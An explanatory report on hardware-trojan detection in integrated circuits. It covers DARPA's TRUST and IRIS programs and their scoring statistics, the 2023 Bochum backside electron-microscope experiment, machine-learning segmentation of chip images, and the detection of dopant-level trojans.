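Wilt, Meitzler and DeVale, the Johns Hopkins engineers who designed the scoring, assumed that the adversary could alter the chip and wanted to know whether an inspector would notice. In *Metrics for TRUST in Integrated Circuits* (2008), they rejected the attack tree, a diagram security engineers often use to assess a system by showing the ways an attacker could reach a goal and how likely each one is. They also gave a factory no credit for past good behaviour, because an attacker may leave many orders alone and alter only the one that justifies the risk.

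The scoring counted any change to the circuit, harmful or not, so the scorers didn't have to judge what a change was for. They needed each method's false alarm rate as well as its detection probability, because an inspector can reach 100% detection by flagging every transistor.

Collins illustrated this with a 64-bit adder of 2,048 transistors inside a chip of a million. An attacker has altered two of the adder's transistors. One inspector examines individual transistors, finds one of the two and wrongly flags four others, which gives a detection probability of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 4 in a million. Another runs a functional test, sees that the adder gives a wrong result and flags the whole adder. This catches both altered transistors but also flags 2,046 good ones, a false-alarm rate of about 2 in 1,000.

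Neither inspector would have met the Phase I targets, because the one with the microscope found too few of the changes and the one with the functional test flagged too many good transistors. DARPA required a detection probability of 90% per transistor for the factory and FPGA tasks and 80% for the design task. Each task used a chip of 100,000 transistors, with a maximum false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 and a limit of 480 hours of combined human and machine time.

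Some search methods don't produce a list of transistors, so the scorers had to convert their findings into transistor counts. For an FPGA, a team reported suspicious logic elements, and the scorers assigned each one a count based on its function. For a ready-made block from an outside vendor, a team could describe the unwanted function in words, and the scorers counted the transistors that implemented it.

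The targets became harder with each phase. *Exploration of Digital Circuits and Transistor-Level Testing in the DARPA TRUST Program* (Tatum, 2015), a master's thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, gives one set of targets covering all three phases. Tatum does not say which task they apply to, but the 80% in Phase I matches the design task. The factory task started at 90%, so its later detection targets were probably higher than the ones below. The last two rows can be calculated from the others.

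| | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection probability | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| Maximum false-alarm rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Transistors in the chip | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000,000 |
| Time limit | 480 hours | 240 hours | 120 hours |
| False alarms at the maximum rate | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Transistors per hour | 208 | 4,167 | 416,667 |

The false-alarm rate had to fall by a factor of 1,000, mainly because the chips grew. The number of false alarms per chip hardly changed, and a person can check 50 or 100 suspicious spots by hand. But the required speed rose by a factor of 2,000, which would be hard to reach without automating nearly all of the work.

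On a chip with 100 billion transistors, about as many as a large AI accelerator has, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 100 million false alarms. An analyst who spent one minute on each would need 190 years of non-stop work. The Phase III rate would produce 100,000 false alarms, which would take about ten weeks at the same pace. Getting back to 100 false alarms would require a rate of 1 in a billion.

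With 100,000 transistors and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, practically every clean chip has some flagged transistors, so someone has to examine them before accepting or rejecting the chip.

### How many changes to plant

Wilt and colleagues also had to decide how large a test should be. A team that finds all three altered transistors in a chip may have an excellent method, but a method that detects only half of all changes would also find all three one time in eight.

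Their formula amounts to assuming at the start that every detection probability from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If a team then finds m of M altered transistors, the probable values follow a beta distribution, a standard curve for unknown proportions. The scorers took the value that the true detection probability exceeds with confidence C:

P_lower = BETAINV(1 − C, m + 1, M − m + 1)

The spreadsheet function BETAINV returns this value. When the team finds all M changes, the chance that the true detection probability is below 90% is 0.9^(M+1). That chance is 10.9% with 20 altered transistors, slightly too high for 90% confidence, and 9.8% with 21. A team that finds every change therefore needs a test with at least 21 altered transistors, and a team that misses one needs at least 37. With 1,000 altered transistors, the team has to find 913, and in still larger tests the required share approaches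 90%.

The limit on false alarms needs a similar margin. A method with a true rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would raise 100 false alarms on average in a chip of 100,000 transistors, with a standard deviation of about ten. A team that raised 95 might have been lucky, so Wilt and colleagues set the limit at 87. A team that raised none could demonstrate the required rate on a chip with only 2,302 transistors.

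The false-alarm rate is much harder to demonstrate for methods that can't single out a transistor. A method that judges blocks of r transistors gives N/r verdicts on a chip with N transistors. To demonstrate the rate on one chip of 100,000 transistors with no false alarms, the blocks have to be smaller than 43 transistors. A power fingerprint usually gives one verdict for the whole chip, so an inspector would have to test about 2,300 clean chips with no false alarms. Wilt and colleagues concluded that such methods would need many test chips. The scoring therefore suited imaging far better than it suited the fingerprints of the IBM study.

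The calculation's weakness is that it treats the 21 altered transistors as independent trials. If they all belong to one trojan, a microscope that shows one of them will probably show its neighbours too, and the test is closer to a single trial. A method that can't detect doping will miss every transistor that differs only in its doping, however many there are, and a high average score from other kinds of change would hide this. If detections were independent, a method with a 90% score would miss both transistors of a two-transistor trojan only one time in a hundred. Collins listed both the independence of detections and the step from transistor scores to a verdict on the chip among the program's key technical challenges.

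### Changes that the factory makes for good reasons

A finished chip never matches its layout file exactly, even when the factory hasn't tampered with it. The factory polishes the wafer flat after depositing each layer of metal, and areas with a lot of metal wear down differently from areas with little. To even out the wear, the factory adds small patches of metal, called fill, in the empty areas and cuts slots or holes, called cheese, in the wide wires.

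Wilt and colleagues wanted the comparison to ignore such changes and report only unexpected ones. Otherwise, changes in a tiny part of one metal layer could produce all 87 false alarms permitted for a chip. The inspector can't disregard every extra piece of metal, though, because a piece that touches two wires connects them. Ordinary fill usually touches nothing, so software can accept a patch after checking that it is isolated. The factory could supply a list of its fill, but the factory is under suspicion, so the inspector would have to check the patches anyway.

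The design task has a similar problem, because the software that places and wires the cells normally adds transistors and connections that are not in the original design code. These form supporting circuits, such as amplifiers for weak signals and the branching network that distributes the clock.

### What the program cost and what it published

Defense Industry Daily's *Secure Semiconductors* lists the main contracts. Raytheon received one worth $11.9 million in October 2007 and $10.7 million for each of the two later phases, the last of which was due to end in February 2011. ISI's contract to make test chips for the other teams to search ran until 2012 and was worth $13 million, more than a quarter of the $46.3 million total for these contracts. That total excludes Luna, the X-ray team, Lincoln Laboratory and the scorers.

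The final scores do not appear to be public. DARPA's summary describes how the scoring worked but gives no detection probability or false-alarm rate for any team in any phase. DARPA had set the targets as go/no-go milestones, so the renewals of Raytheon's contract suggest that it probably met them or came close enough to continue. The renewals don't show which changes its group found, in which task or at what cost.

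Other documents suggest that the program had not solved the problem by its last year. *Trusted Sources, Supply Challenges and Solutions* (Pope, 2010), a Pentagon presentation from the month Raytheon received its final contract, describes destructive methods as the only way then available to confirm a chip's design.

The X-ray team published more than the others. SSRL's *X-ray Nanotomography Imaging for Circuit Integrity* (2011) reports three-dimensional images of chips with a resolution of 30 nanometres, made using the synchrotron at Stanford, a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays. The microscope's field of view was only 30 micrometres wide, so scanning a whole chip meant combining a very large number of images. One published picture, USC Information Sciences Institute's *Inside a Chip*, shows part of a 90 nm chip from the contacts up to the third metal layer. It covers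 an area of 10 by 10 micrometres, and a chip of two square centimetres contains two million areas of that size.

The images showed the metal wiring well but hardly showed the gates and doped regions of the transistors. University of Southern California's patent *Verification of integrated circuits against malicious circuit insertions and modifications* argued that this was less of a problem than it seems, because an attacker can hardly add a working logic gate without adding metal to connect it. This is a good argument for added logic, but it doesn't cover an attacker who only weakens an existing transistor. The patent proposed catching that kind of change with functional tests and special structures in the design.

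Scanning time was the larger obstacle. Martz, Kallman and colleagues (2013) predicted in *X-ray Nanoscope for Electronics Assurance* that scanning a two-square-centimetre chip would take about 1,000 days. That is 50 times the Phase I limit, although the 100,000 transistors of a Phase I chip would fill only a small part of that area. They estimated six years for a chip twice as large, but thought that faster exposures and fewer viewing angles could reduce this to four months.

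Martz and colleagues worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which received the program's X-ray microscope when the funding ended. Their report reproduces an April 2013 email in which Kerry Bernstein, the DARPA manager handling the handover, called the instrument "not yet a turn-key" solution for reverse engineering. A Pentagon electronics agency, another candidate to receive the microscope, had wanted to use it for routine inspections, but Bernstein considered that premature.

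Tatum later examined netlist comparison, a step that TRUST's software relied on. He drew small circuits, extracted one netlist from the circuit diagram and another from the metal layout, and compared them with a matching program. In one experiment he connected two inverters with four different wires: a normal one, a wide one, a long one, and one that was both long and wide. He concluded that the TRUST approach did not effectively check for faults in wire width or length. It also ignored stray capacitance, the unintended storage of charge between neighbouring wires, which can make a real chip fail.

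Tatum worked with design software and small circuits, not fabricated chips, so his results don't measure how well the TRUST teams searched. But they are relevant to sabotaged wiring. A factory that thins a wire leaves the netlist unchanged, so an inspector has to compare the shapes of the wires to notice the change.

### IRIS, the successor program

In TRUST, those looking for trojans typically had a trusted version of the design, which buyers of commercial chips lack. In September 2010 DARPA invited proposals for Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits (IRIS), a program to work out what a chip does by examining the chip itself, then decide whether anyone has maliciously modified it.

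According to DARPA's *IRIS*, the inspector would have only limited specifications and would have to leave the chip intact. Imaging would first identify the transistors and other components, and software would then determine how they connect. DARPA described this second stage as NP-complete, so no known algorithm for it is fast on every large case.

IRIS also aimed to predict a chip's useful life from tests on a few samples, using knowledge of how transistors and wires age. This is relevant to sabotage as well as ordinary quality. USC Viterbi's *Good Chip, Bad Chip, Evil Chip* (2011) says ISI's contract was meant to detect potential failures, whether inadvertent or deliberate.

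ISI again supplied the test material, which could be finished chips or design files for custom chips or FPGAs. Defense Industry Daily lists two awards to the institute under the same contract number, $6.6 million in February 2011 and $8.4 million in August 2012. IRIS lasted much longer than TRUST. Arizona Board of Regents' *Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits (IRIS) Phase III* records a $264,184 grant that ran from April 2016 to May 2018.

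DARPA now lists IRIS as complete but gives no results. The public summary of ISI's report on the test material, *IRIS (Integrity and Reliability in Integrated Circuits) Test Article Generation (ITAG)* (Draper and French, 2015), contains no detection scores either. It is therefore unclear whether any team recovered the function of a whole chip without destroying it, or found a trojan that way.

Published research gives some idea of how hard the last step is. *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Structural and Functional Analyses* (Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues, 2014) describes software that takes a netlist without labels or structure and looks for familiar parts, such as adders and counters. On a large system-on-chip, which combines a processor with many other functions, the software accounted for 68% of the gates. It also helped a human analyst find trojans in a netlist.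 However, it started with a complete netlist, which an inspector would first have to extract from the chip, and it left about a third of the gates for the analyst to explain.

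## Chip teardown under the electron microscope: the Bochum experiment of 2023

DARPA never published the detection scores of its TRUST teams. In 2023, researchers in Bochum, Germany, published the scores, images and software from their own teardown search. They compared four chips with layout files that contained 40 deliberate mismatches and found 37 of them. They imaged only the transistor level of each chip, from the back. This is much quicker than a full teardown but leaves most of the wiring unchecked.

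### Two ways to reach the circuit

An electron beam penetrates only a short distance into a chip, so an inspector has to remove whatever covers the circuit, starting with the package. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, reports that most packages are plastic and that laboratories usually dissolve them in acid. Some advanced packages hold several dies under one metal lid, which the laboratory mills away.

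Inspectors who work from the front start at the top metal layer and go down. Many first cut straight through one copy of the chip, because the cut edge shows the material and thickness of every layer. On a second copy, they remove one layer with chemicals, polishing or an ion beam, photograph what lies beneath, and repeat.

The inspector has to keep the surface flat while grinding, because a tilt would cut through the wires in one corner while insulation still covers them in another. The inspector also has to stop at the right depth, since a layer ground away too far is lost. Karadağ and colleagues write that perfect results require several samples of the same chip. In *Detecting Hardware Trojans Inserted by Untrusted Foundry using Physical Inspection*, Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues say a teardown takes 50 to 100 chips and months of work, although they were proposing a quicker alternative.

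The inspector sees every wire and via as well as the transistors. Software can trace the connections from layer to layer and rebuild the netlist. A buyer with a trusted layout file can also use the images to find a wire that someone cut or rerouted.

The other approach is to turn the die over and remove the silicon from the back until the transistors are close to the surface. This is simpler, because the inspector removes a single material instead of alternating layers of metal and insulator. Vashistha's group at the University of Florida used a computer-controlled mill to thin the silicon to 1 or 2 micrometres. A die bends as it gets thinner, so the machine kept measuring the curvature and adjusting its polishing to match.

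In the resulting images, the silicon is dark, the insulating trenches are grey, and the contacts are bright dots because their dense metal scatters more electrons. Most types of standard cell have their own pattern of dots and trenches, so an inspector can usually identify each cell's type. An added gate shows up as dots where the layout file lists an empty filler cell.

The backside image does not show the upper wiring, so it misses a rerouted wire there. A stronger beam reaches somewhat deeper. Vashistha and colleagues saw the doped regions at 5 kilovolts and, at 10 kilovolts, also features of the gates and metal above them, but a single picture with several levels superimposed cannot replace separate images of each layer. They defended the approach on the grounds that most trojans in published collections involve changes at the transistor level. But researchers designed those trojans,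 and an attacker who expects a backside inspection could choose a different kind.

### Scanning time and the earlier Florida experiment

A scanning electron microscope moves its beam across the sample point by point and counts the electrons that come back. For metal layers, inspectors usually collect the electrons that bounce back from inside the material, because metal returns more of them than insulation does. For transistor gates, they collect the slower electrons that the beam knocks out of the surface, which show the surface's shape.

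The minimum scanning time follows from the number of points:

T = A · t / s²

Here A is the area, t the time the beam spends on each point and s the width of a pixel. Halving the pixel width quadruples the scan time. Increasing t reduces noise but lengthens the scan in proportion.

Vashistha and colleagues measured the imaging time in 2018 on a smart-card chip 1.5 millimetres square, using pictures of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels. When each picture covered a square 100 micrometres wide and the beam spent one microsecond on each pixel, imaging the whole chip took 22 and a half minutes. The formula gives about 16 minutes, and the rest is presumably overhead. With pictures only 20 micrometres wide, the pixels shrank from 49 to 10 nanometres and the time rose to more than nine hours. Increasing the time per pixel to 32 microseconds raised it to 11 days. University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner*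 (2021) lists a scan of almost 31 days for a 130 nm chip of the same size.

The Florida team therefore tried to make do with fast, noisy images of the chip under inspection. It had no layout file and used one slow, careful scan as the trusted reference. Its software aligned the two sets of images, filtered out noise, reduced both to black and white, and compared them window by window using the structural similarity index:

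SSIM(x, y) = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂))

For two windows x and y, μ is the average brightness, σ² the variance and σₓᵧ the covariance, while C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1. If two windows have the same average brightness and variance but unrelated patterns, their covariance and score are both near zero. The software marked low-scoring places as suspicious.

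The researchers imitated a trojan by editing the inspected images, not the silicon, for example by turning a NAND gate into a NOR gate or by inserting inverters. The software found such edits, but it also marked specks caused by noise. The team filtered out the specks by shrinking every marked spot by a few pixels, but its pictures of the filtered results still show false alarms and a missed change. It reported no detection probability or false-alarm rate. The method did detect more kinds of changes than an earlier technique that subtracted one front-side image from another and, according to Vashistha and colleagues, could find only added gates and transistors.

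Their advice on sampling is too optimistic. They suggest that a government ordering 1,000 chips should inspect 80, and write that if all 80 are clean, the buyer can claim with 95% confidence that the other 920 are too. But if 35 of the 1,000 chips carried a trojan, a random sample of 80 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. At 95% confidence, 80 clean chips therefore rule out only the possibility that more than about 35 are infected. A single infected chip would escape the sample 92% of the time. Sampling works much better if every chip carries the trojan.

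### Forty mismatches in four chips

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues measured how well a backside search works on whole chips as transistors shrink. They presented the study at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2023. The team came from Ruhr University Bochum, the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, also in Bochum, the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium, and Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office.

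Thorben Moos had designed several chips during his doctorate and had them manufactured, so the team had both the chips and their layout files. It chose four, made in 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) explains that Moos changed the layout files because nobody could add a trojan to a finished chip. If the chip contains a NAND gate and the altered file lists a NOR gate, the inspector faces the same mismatch as if the factory had replaced a NOR gate with a NAND gate.

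Moos's side, the red team, made ten changes to each chip's design file at random positions, always replacing a cell with one of the same size. Six of the changes swapped one logic cell for another. The other four put a filler cell where the chip has a logic cell, so that the chip appeared to contain an added one. A slide from the team's talk reverses these numbers, but the results table and the dataset record (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*) both list six replaced cells and four added ones. Across the four chips, 40 of 3,410,580 cells differed from the file, or about one in 85,000.

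The blue team received the chips and the altered files and had to find the mismatches without knowing where they were.

### From silicon to labelled cells

The blue team milled away most of the silicon from the back of each chip and dissolved the rest with choline hydroxide, an alkaline solution. The team then photographed the exposed layer with an electron microscope in several thousand tiles, each overlapping its neighbours by 10%. The full dataset takes up 300 gibibytes.

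The team joined the tiles with a stitching program called MIST. Such programs find the position where the overlapping strips of two neighbouring tiles match, then adjust all the positions together so that small errors do not add up across the chip.

The next task was to lay the coordinates of the layout file over this mosaic. The image is mirrored, because the microscope looks at the chip from behind. Shifting, scaling and rotating it did not produce a good enough match, since stitching errors had distorted the rectangular chip into a slight trapezoid. The team used a perspective transformation, which moves a point (x, y) in the layout to the position (x′, y′) in the image:

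x′ = (ax + by + c) / (gx + hy + 1)

y′ = (dx + ey + f) / (gx + hy + 1)

The eight unknown numbers, a to h, are calculated from the positions of the chip's four corners, each of which gives two equations. The rest of the alignment involved manual work. According to the instructions for the team's software, emsec's *ChipSuite*, the user checks about every fifth tile and notes how far the outlines from the file are offset from the visible cells. The program then interpolates the correction for the tiles in between. An error of one cell's width would give every nearby cell the wrong name.

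Once the outlines fitted, the software could cut out a small picture of each cell and label it with the name from the file. It used two tests, one for each kind of change.

To find added cells, the program looked for contacts where the file lists a filler cell, since filler cells have almost none. It suppressed noise, kept only the bright pixels and searched them for round spots of the right size with enough contrast with their surroundings.

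For replaced cells, it used template matching. The program took one picture of each cell type as the template and compared every other cell of the same name with it. A common score for such a comparison is the correlation between the brightness values aᵢ and bᵢ of corresponding pixels:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²)

Here ā and b̄ are the average brightnesses of the two pictures. A perfect match scores 1, and the program flags cells that score below a threshold. Some cell types differ only in the position of a few contacts, so their pictures correlate strongly. For these, the team reduced each picture to a mask of only the detected contacts and compared the masks.

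The template for each cell type came from the chip itself. According to Dorschel and colleagues, it was the first example of that type that the program encountered. The published layout files contain only the outlines and anonymised names of the cells, which is enough to run the search. The method therefore checks whether all cells with the same name look alike, but not whether they match the shapes in the original drawing. If a factory altered every copy of a cell type in the same way, the template would contain the same alteration and the program would not detect it.

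### What the blue team found

The table gives the results for each chip. Total false alarms and cells per false alarm are calculated from the other figures.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area (square millimetres) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
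| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| False alarms for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| All false alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Cells per false alarm | 3,300 | 95,000 | 61,000 | 4,100 |
| Imaging time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Analysis time (hours) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The team found every added cell in all four chips and every replaced cell in the three older ones. It missed half of the replaced cells in the 28 nm chip.

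The TRUST program's scoring formula counted altered transistors, but it can also be used to judge how strong these results for cells are. Finding 37 of 40 demonstrates a detection probability of at least 84%, with 90% confidence. This falls short of the 90% that DARPA required for the factory task in its first year. The false-alarm rate, about 1 in 6,600 cells, would have been well within that year's limit of 1 in 1,000. For replaced cells at 28 nm, finding three of six demonstrates a detection probability of only 28%.

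The false alarms are manageable. On the 28 nm chip, a person would have to pick out seven real changes from 367 flagged cells, which takes about six hours at one minute per cell, compared with 36 hours for the imaging. The misses matter far more, because nobody reviews the three replaced cells that the program passed as normal.

The reported times cover the microscope and the detection software but leave out the milling, the etching and the manual alignment. emsec advises users not to spend more than a day fine-tuning the settings. In *Unlocking Hardware Security*, a later talk on the project, Walendy, e7p and Becker point out that only the imaging requires an advanced laboratory. A single run of the analysis over one chip takes less than two hours on a modern laptop.

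### Dust, noise and thresholds

Dust and debris caused 161 of the 517 false alarms. According to Ruhr University Bochum, a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip. A reviewer will recognise the dirt immediately but won't know which cell lies under it. That spot remains uninspected until someone images the same spot on another chip from the same order, where the dirt will probably be elsewhere.

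Noise is harder to deal with. A contact in the 28 nm images covers only a few pixels, and random variation in their brightness can create a false dot or erase a real one. The team could have reduced the 343 false alarms for replaced cells by lowering its threshold to accept more noise, but it would probably have missed more real changes.

The researchers recommended microscopes built for imaging chips, a clean room to keep out dust, and machine learning to interpret poor images. Dorschel and colleagues later reanalysed the images and found that sharper pictures would solve only part of the problem, because different cells in the 28 nm library also look more alike.

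The 90 nm chip has the largest structures, yet it produced 136 false alarms, more than 20 times as many as the 65 nm chip. Dorschel and colleagues note that the thresholds depended on the set of images. With one chip per process, the experiment cannot separate the effect of smaller transistors from the effects of image quality and tuning.

### How a real attack would differ

The red team chose its cells at random. A competent attacker would look for a pair of cells that do different things but are hard to tell apart from the back of the chip. The three misses at 28 nm suggest that such pairs exist. The experiment therefore measures how well the inspection detects arbitrary swaps, and an attacker who knows the method should evade it more often.

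A working trojan usually needs several changed cells, and an inspector only has to find one of them to reject the chip. If each replaced cell at 28 nm had an independent 50% chance of being missed, a trojan made of five replaced cells would go undetected about 3% of the time. But as in DARPA's scoring, misses are not independent, because an attacker can use the same hard-to-see swap five times.

Real added gates also need wires to carry signals in and out. The simulated ones had no suspicious wiring, because the chips were genuine and only the design files had been altered. This did not affect the search, which imaged only the transistor level. However, the experiment did not test how likely a trojan is to be caught by its wiring, or whether changes to the wiring alone can be detected.

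The comparison also depends on a trusted layout file. An honest factory adds metal fill, which complicated such comparisons in TRUST, and Vashistha and colleagues write that it may also add or remove contacts and sometimes moves or resizes logic cells. They assume the factory will tell the designer about these changes, though an inspector would still have to check.

*EVHA* (Al Hasan, Mostafiz and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to get trusted reference images from the inspected chip itself. The designer fills unused space with a test circuit that contains every type of cell in the design. After manufacture, the buyer tests these cells electrically, which is feasible because the circuit exists only for that purpose. Images of the cells that pass then serve as references for the rest of the chip. To avoid detection, a factory that altered every ordinary copy of a cell type would also have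 to alter the reference cell without failing the electrical test.

Al Hasan's group also aimed to scan a 22 nm chip of 4 by 4 millimetres in less than a day, which would be about 25 times the area per hour that the Bochum team managed on its 28 nm chip. The group planned to scan the whole area quickly, then return to selected places for sharper images. It also planned a trial on 28 nm test chips containing trojans. *Physical and Functional Reverse Engineering Challenges for Advanced Semiconductor Solutions* describes another project that included experimental trojans in a design, as part of developing a complete teardown process for chips of 40 nm and below.

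### Reading the wiring with machine learning

To check the wiring as well, an inspector has to delayer the chip from the front and identify the metal lines in every layer. Software identifies the lines by classifying each pixel as metal or insulation, a task called segmentation. A common tool is U-Net, a neural network trained on images in which people have marked the metal.

If the software misses a few pixels across a wire, the wire appears cut in two, and if it adds a few between neighbouring wires, they appear joined. Either mistake can change the circuit but barely affects a score based on the share of correct pixels. Researchers therefore also count electrically significant differences, which are false breaks, false connections, missed lines and invented lines.

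Even rare mistakes add up to a lot of work because there are so many images. Wilson, Lu and colleagues estimate in *REFICS* that a single chip requires several hundred thousand images and that resolving doubtful places by hand takes several hundred hours. Sharper images would reduce the doubt but could increase scanning time by orders of magnitude.

A model trained on one chip often fails on another, because materials, shapes and microscope settings all vary. Training on many chips would help, but companies rarely share images of their circuits. Wilson and colleagues therefore simulated the microscope, using about 10,000 standard cells from two libraries (90 nm and 32/28 nm) to produce 800,000 artificial images with realistic noise, beam drift and stitching errors. The software drew each image from a known layout, so the correct answer was known too. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality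 in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) takes up the same idea.

*Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) describes using federated learning to train a U-Net on electron-microscope images of chips, which the researchers believed nobody had tried before. In federated learning, each company trains a copy of the model on its own images and shares only the changes to the model, so confidential images don't have to be collected in one place.

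*SAMSEM* (Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published test of whether such a model works on unfamiliar chips. The researchers started with Segment Anything Model 2, which Meta had trained to outline objects in everyday pictures. Without further training, it had an error rate of 75.6% on chip images, counting only electrically significant differences. The researchers then trained it on images of metal layers. Their full collection covered 48 layers from 14 chips, made in processes from 200 nm to 20 nm.

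The researchers made two main changes. Meta's model shrinks every picture to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which would blur fine lines together in microscope images, since these are often 10,000 pixels wide. The researchers therefore built a system that works at several scales. In training, they also added a penalty for every broken or wrongly joined line to the usual penalty for wrong pixels.

After training on images of seven of the chips, the model had an error rate of 0.72% on other images of the same seven, compared with 4.44% for the best earlier method the researchers could reproduce. On the seven chips left out of training, the error rates were 5.53% for the new model and 22.25% for the earlier method. A final version, trained on 90% of the images from all 14 chips, had an error rate of 0.62%, again on chips included in its training. Training took about 69 hours on one Nvidia H100 accelerator,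 and the finished model runs on consumer hardware.

These are large improvements, but they still leave a lot of manual work. If 0.62% of the lines in a layer of a million were wrong, an inspector comparing them with the layout file would have 6,200 places to check, which would take about 100 hours at one minute each. At the error rate for unfamiliar chips, it would take more than 900 hours. A rerouted wire would be one mismatch among thousands. The model also leaves out the vias, which Gehrmann and colleagues say simpler methods can detect reliably. It doesn't speed up preparing and imaging the chip either, which they estimate can take weeks to months.

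Research on newer chips is scarce. Leaving aside some much older work, Karadağ and colleagues found 40 papers on chip teardown that stated the chips' manufacturing process. Most dealt with processes between 180 and 28 nm. Only four covered 22 nm or below, where manufacturers replaced flat transistors with upright fins, and none covered the newest design, in which the gate surrounds the channel on all sides. Few results are easy to check. Karadağ and colleagues examined all 30 sets of software, images or other material released with the 187 papers in their survey, and could reproduce the key results with only seven.

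## Changes that electron-microscope images miss: doping and look-alike cells

The Bochum team recognised cells by their bright contacts and grey trenches, so it could find only changes that altered this pattern. A factory can change a transistor's doping without changing any visible shape. It can also replace a cell with one that performs a different function but has contacts in almost the same places.

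### Doping changes

Doping makes silicon either n-type, with surplus electrons, or p-type, with missing electrons. The factory first dopes large areas of the chip, called wells, as one type or the other, then forms transistor regions of the opposite type inside them. Where the two types touch, they form a junction that lets current through in only one direction, which electrically isolates the transistor from its well. If a region is the same type as its well, there is no such junction, and the transistor cannot switch properly. Its cell may then output a constant 0 or 1, whatever its inputs are.

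In 2013 Georg Becker and three colleagues proposed a trojan made entirely of doping changes. The attacker adds no parts and moves no wires. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) calls the approach "extremely stealthy". Threatpost's *Researchers Develop Undetectable Hardware Trojans* quotes the team as saying that the altered circuit "appears legitimate on all wiring layers". The team therefore expected it to evade most detection methods, including close optical inspection and comparison with golden chips.

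One of the team's two test cases was the design of the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Computers use such generators to create encryption keys. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues, 2015) explains that the trojan holds all but 32 of the generator's internal bits constant. This reduces the possibilities an outsider must check to guess a 128-bit number from 2^128 to 2^32, or about 4.3 billion. A computer that checks a billion per second can try them all in about four seconds. The numbers still pass the standard randomness tests because the generator encrypts its internal bits before it outputs them, and encrypted data looks random even when the inputs hardly vary.

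The generator also tests itself whenever it powers up. It feeds a fixed series of inputs through its circuits and compresses the results into a 32-bit signature, which it compares with the correct one. An altered circuit has about one chance in 4.3 billion of producing the correct signature by accident. But a manufacturer that knows the inputs in advance can look for an alteration that passes the test.

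Dubrova and colleagues therefore proposed keeping the test inputs secret until the chip is made. In one version, the buyer programs a key into the finished chip, and the test inputs depend on that key. In another, a remote computer chooses new inputs for each test and checks the result. The researchers worked through a four-bit example but did not build a chip. A dishonest factory could tamper with the key-based self-test, as it could with other detection circuits. The remote version is less exposed to such tampering because the result is checked outside the chip.

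Measuring the chip's power use is unlikely to help. According to Dubrova and colleagues, the trojan alters only 4 of the 32 transistors in each affected memory element, and the rest of the chip behaves as designed.

### How an electron microscope can show doping

*Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that an inspector can see the type of doping, which Becker's team had assumed was impossible a year earlier. Their assumption was plausible because even a heavily doped region contains only about one foreign atom for every 242 silicon atoms. Sugawara's group, from Mitsubishi Electric and Ritsumeikan University in Japan, used passive voltage contrast, which reveals doping through its effect on electric charge. Chip manufacturers already used this technique to find faults.

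At a suitable voltage, the microscope's beam knocks more electrons out of the surface than it delivers, so the surface becomes positively charged. This charge pulls some of the escaping electrons back before they reach the detector, which makes the spot look darker. Electrons flowing in through the silicon reduce the charge. A contact connected to a large conducting area receives many of these electrons and stays bright, while one connected to a small, isolated area receives few and turns dark.

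The size of the conducting area depends on the doping. A p-type region in a p-type well connects to the well and to the body of the chip below, which is also p-type, so its contact looks white. An n-type region in an n-type well connects to the well but not to the body, so its contact looks light grey. In a normal transistor, a junction separates the region from its well, so contacts look dark grey on p-type regions in n-type wells and black on n-type regions in p-type wells. An altered transistor therefore has brighter contacts than a normal one in the same kind of well.

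To use this effect, the inspector has to remove every metal layer from the front of the chip until the tops of the contacts are exposed. Sugawara and colleagues did this by mechanical polishing. Their test chip, made in a 180 nm process, held ten copies each of ten differently doped cells. The cells were hardly distinguishable under an optical microscope at 100 times magnification, but an electron microscope at 8,000 times showed clear differences between the contacts. A focused ion beam, which scans the surface with ions instead of electrons, distinguished some of the four doping combinations but not all.

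The cells on this chip were part of a technique for protecting designs from copying, which stores information in the doping, where a competitor is not supposed to be able to read it. They were not trojans, but the physics is the same, so the experiment refutes the claim that such changes are invisible. However, the researchers knew what the chip contained and where, and they did not measure how often an inspector would find an unknown change among millions of normal transistors. They also pointed out that a company that hides its circuits in the doping to prevent copying has a conflict of interest, because it benefits from the same property that hides a trojan.

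The Bochum team's backside imaging is poorly suited to this method because they dissolved the silicon behind the transistors, and that silicon supplies the electrons that create the contrast. An inspector who wants both kinds of image would probably need a second chip. Vashistha's group in Florida did see doped regions from the back of a thinned chip, but the location of a region does not reveal whether its doping is the right type.

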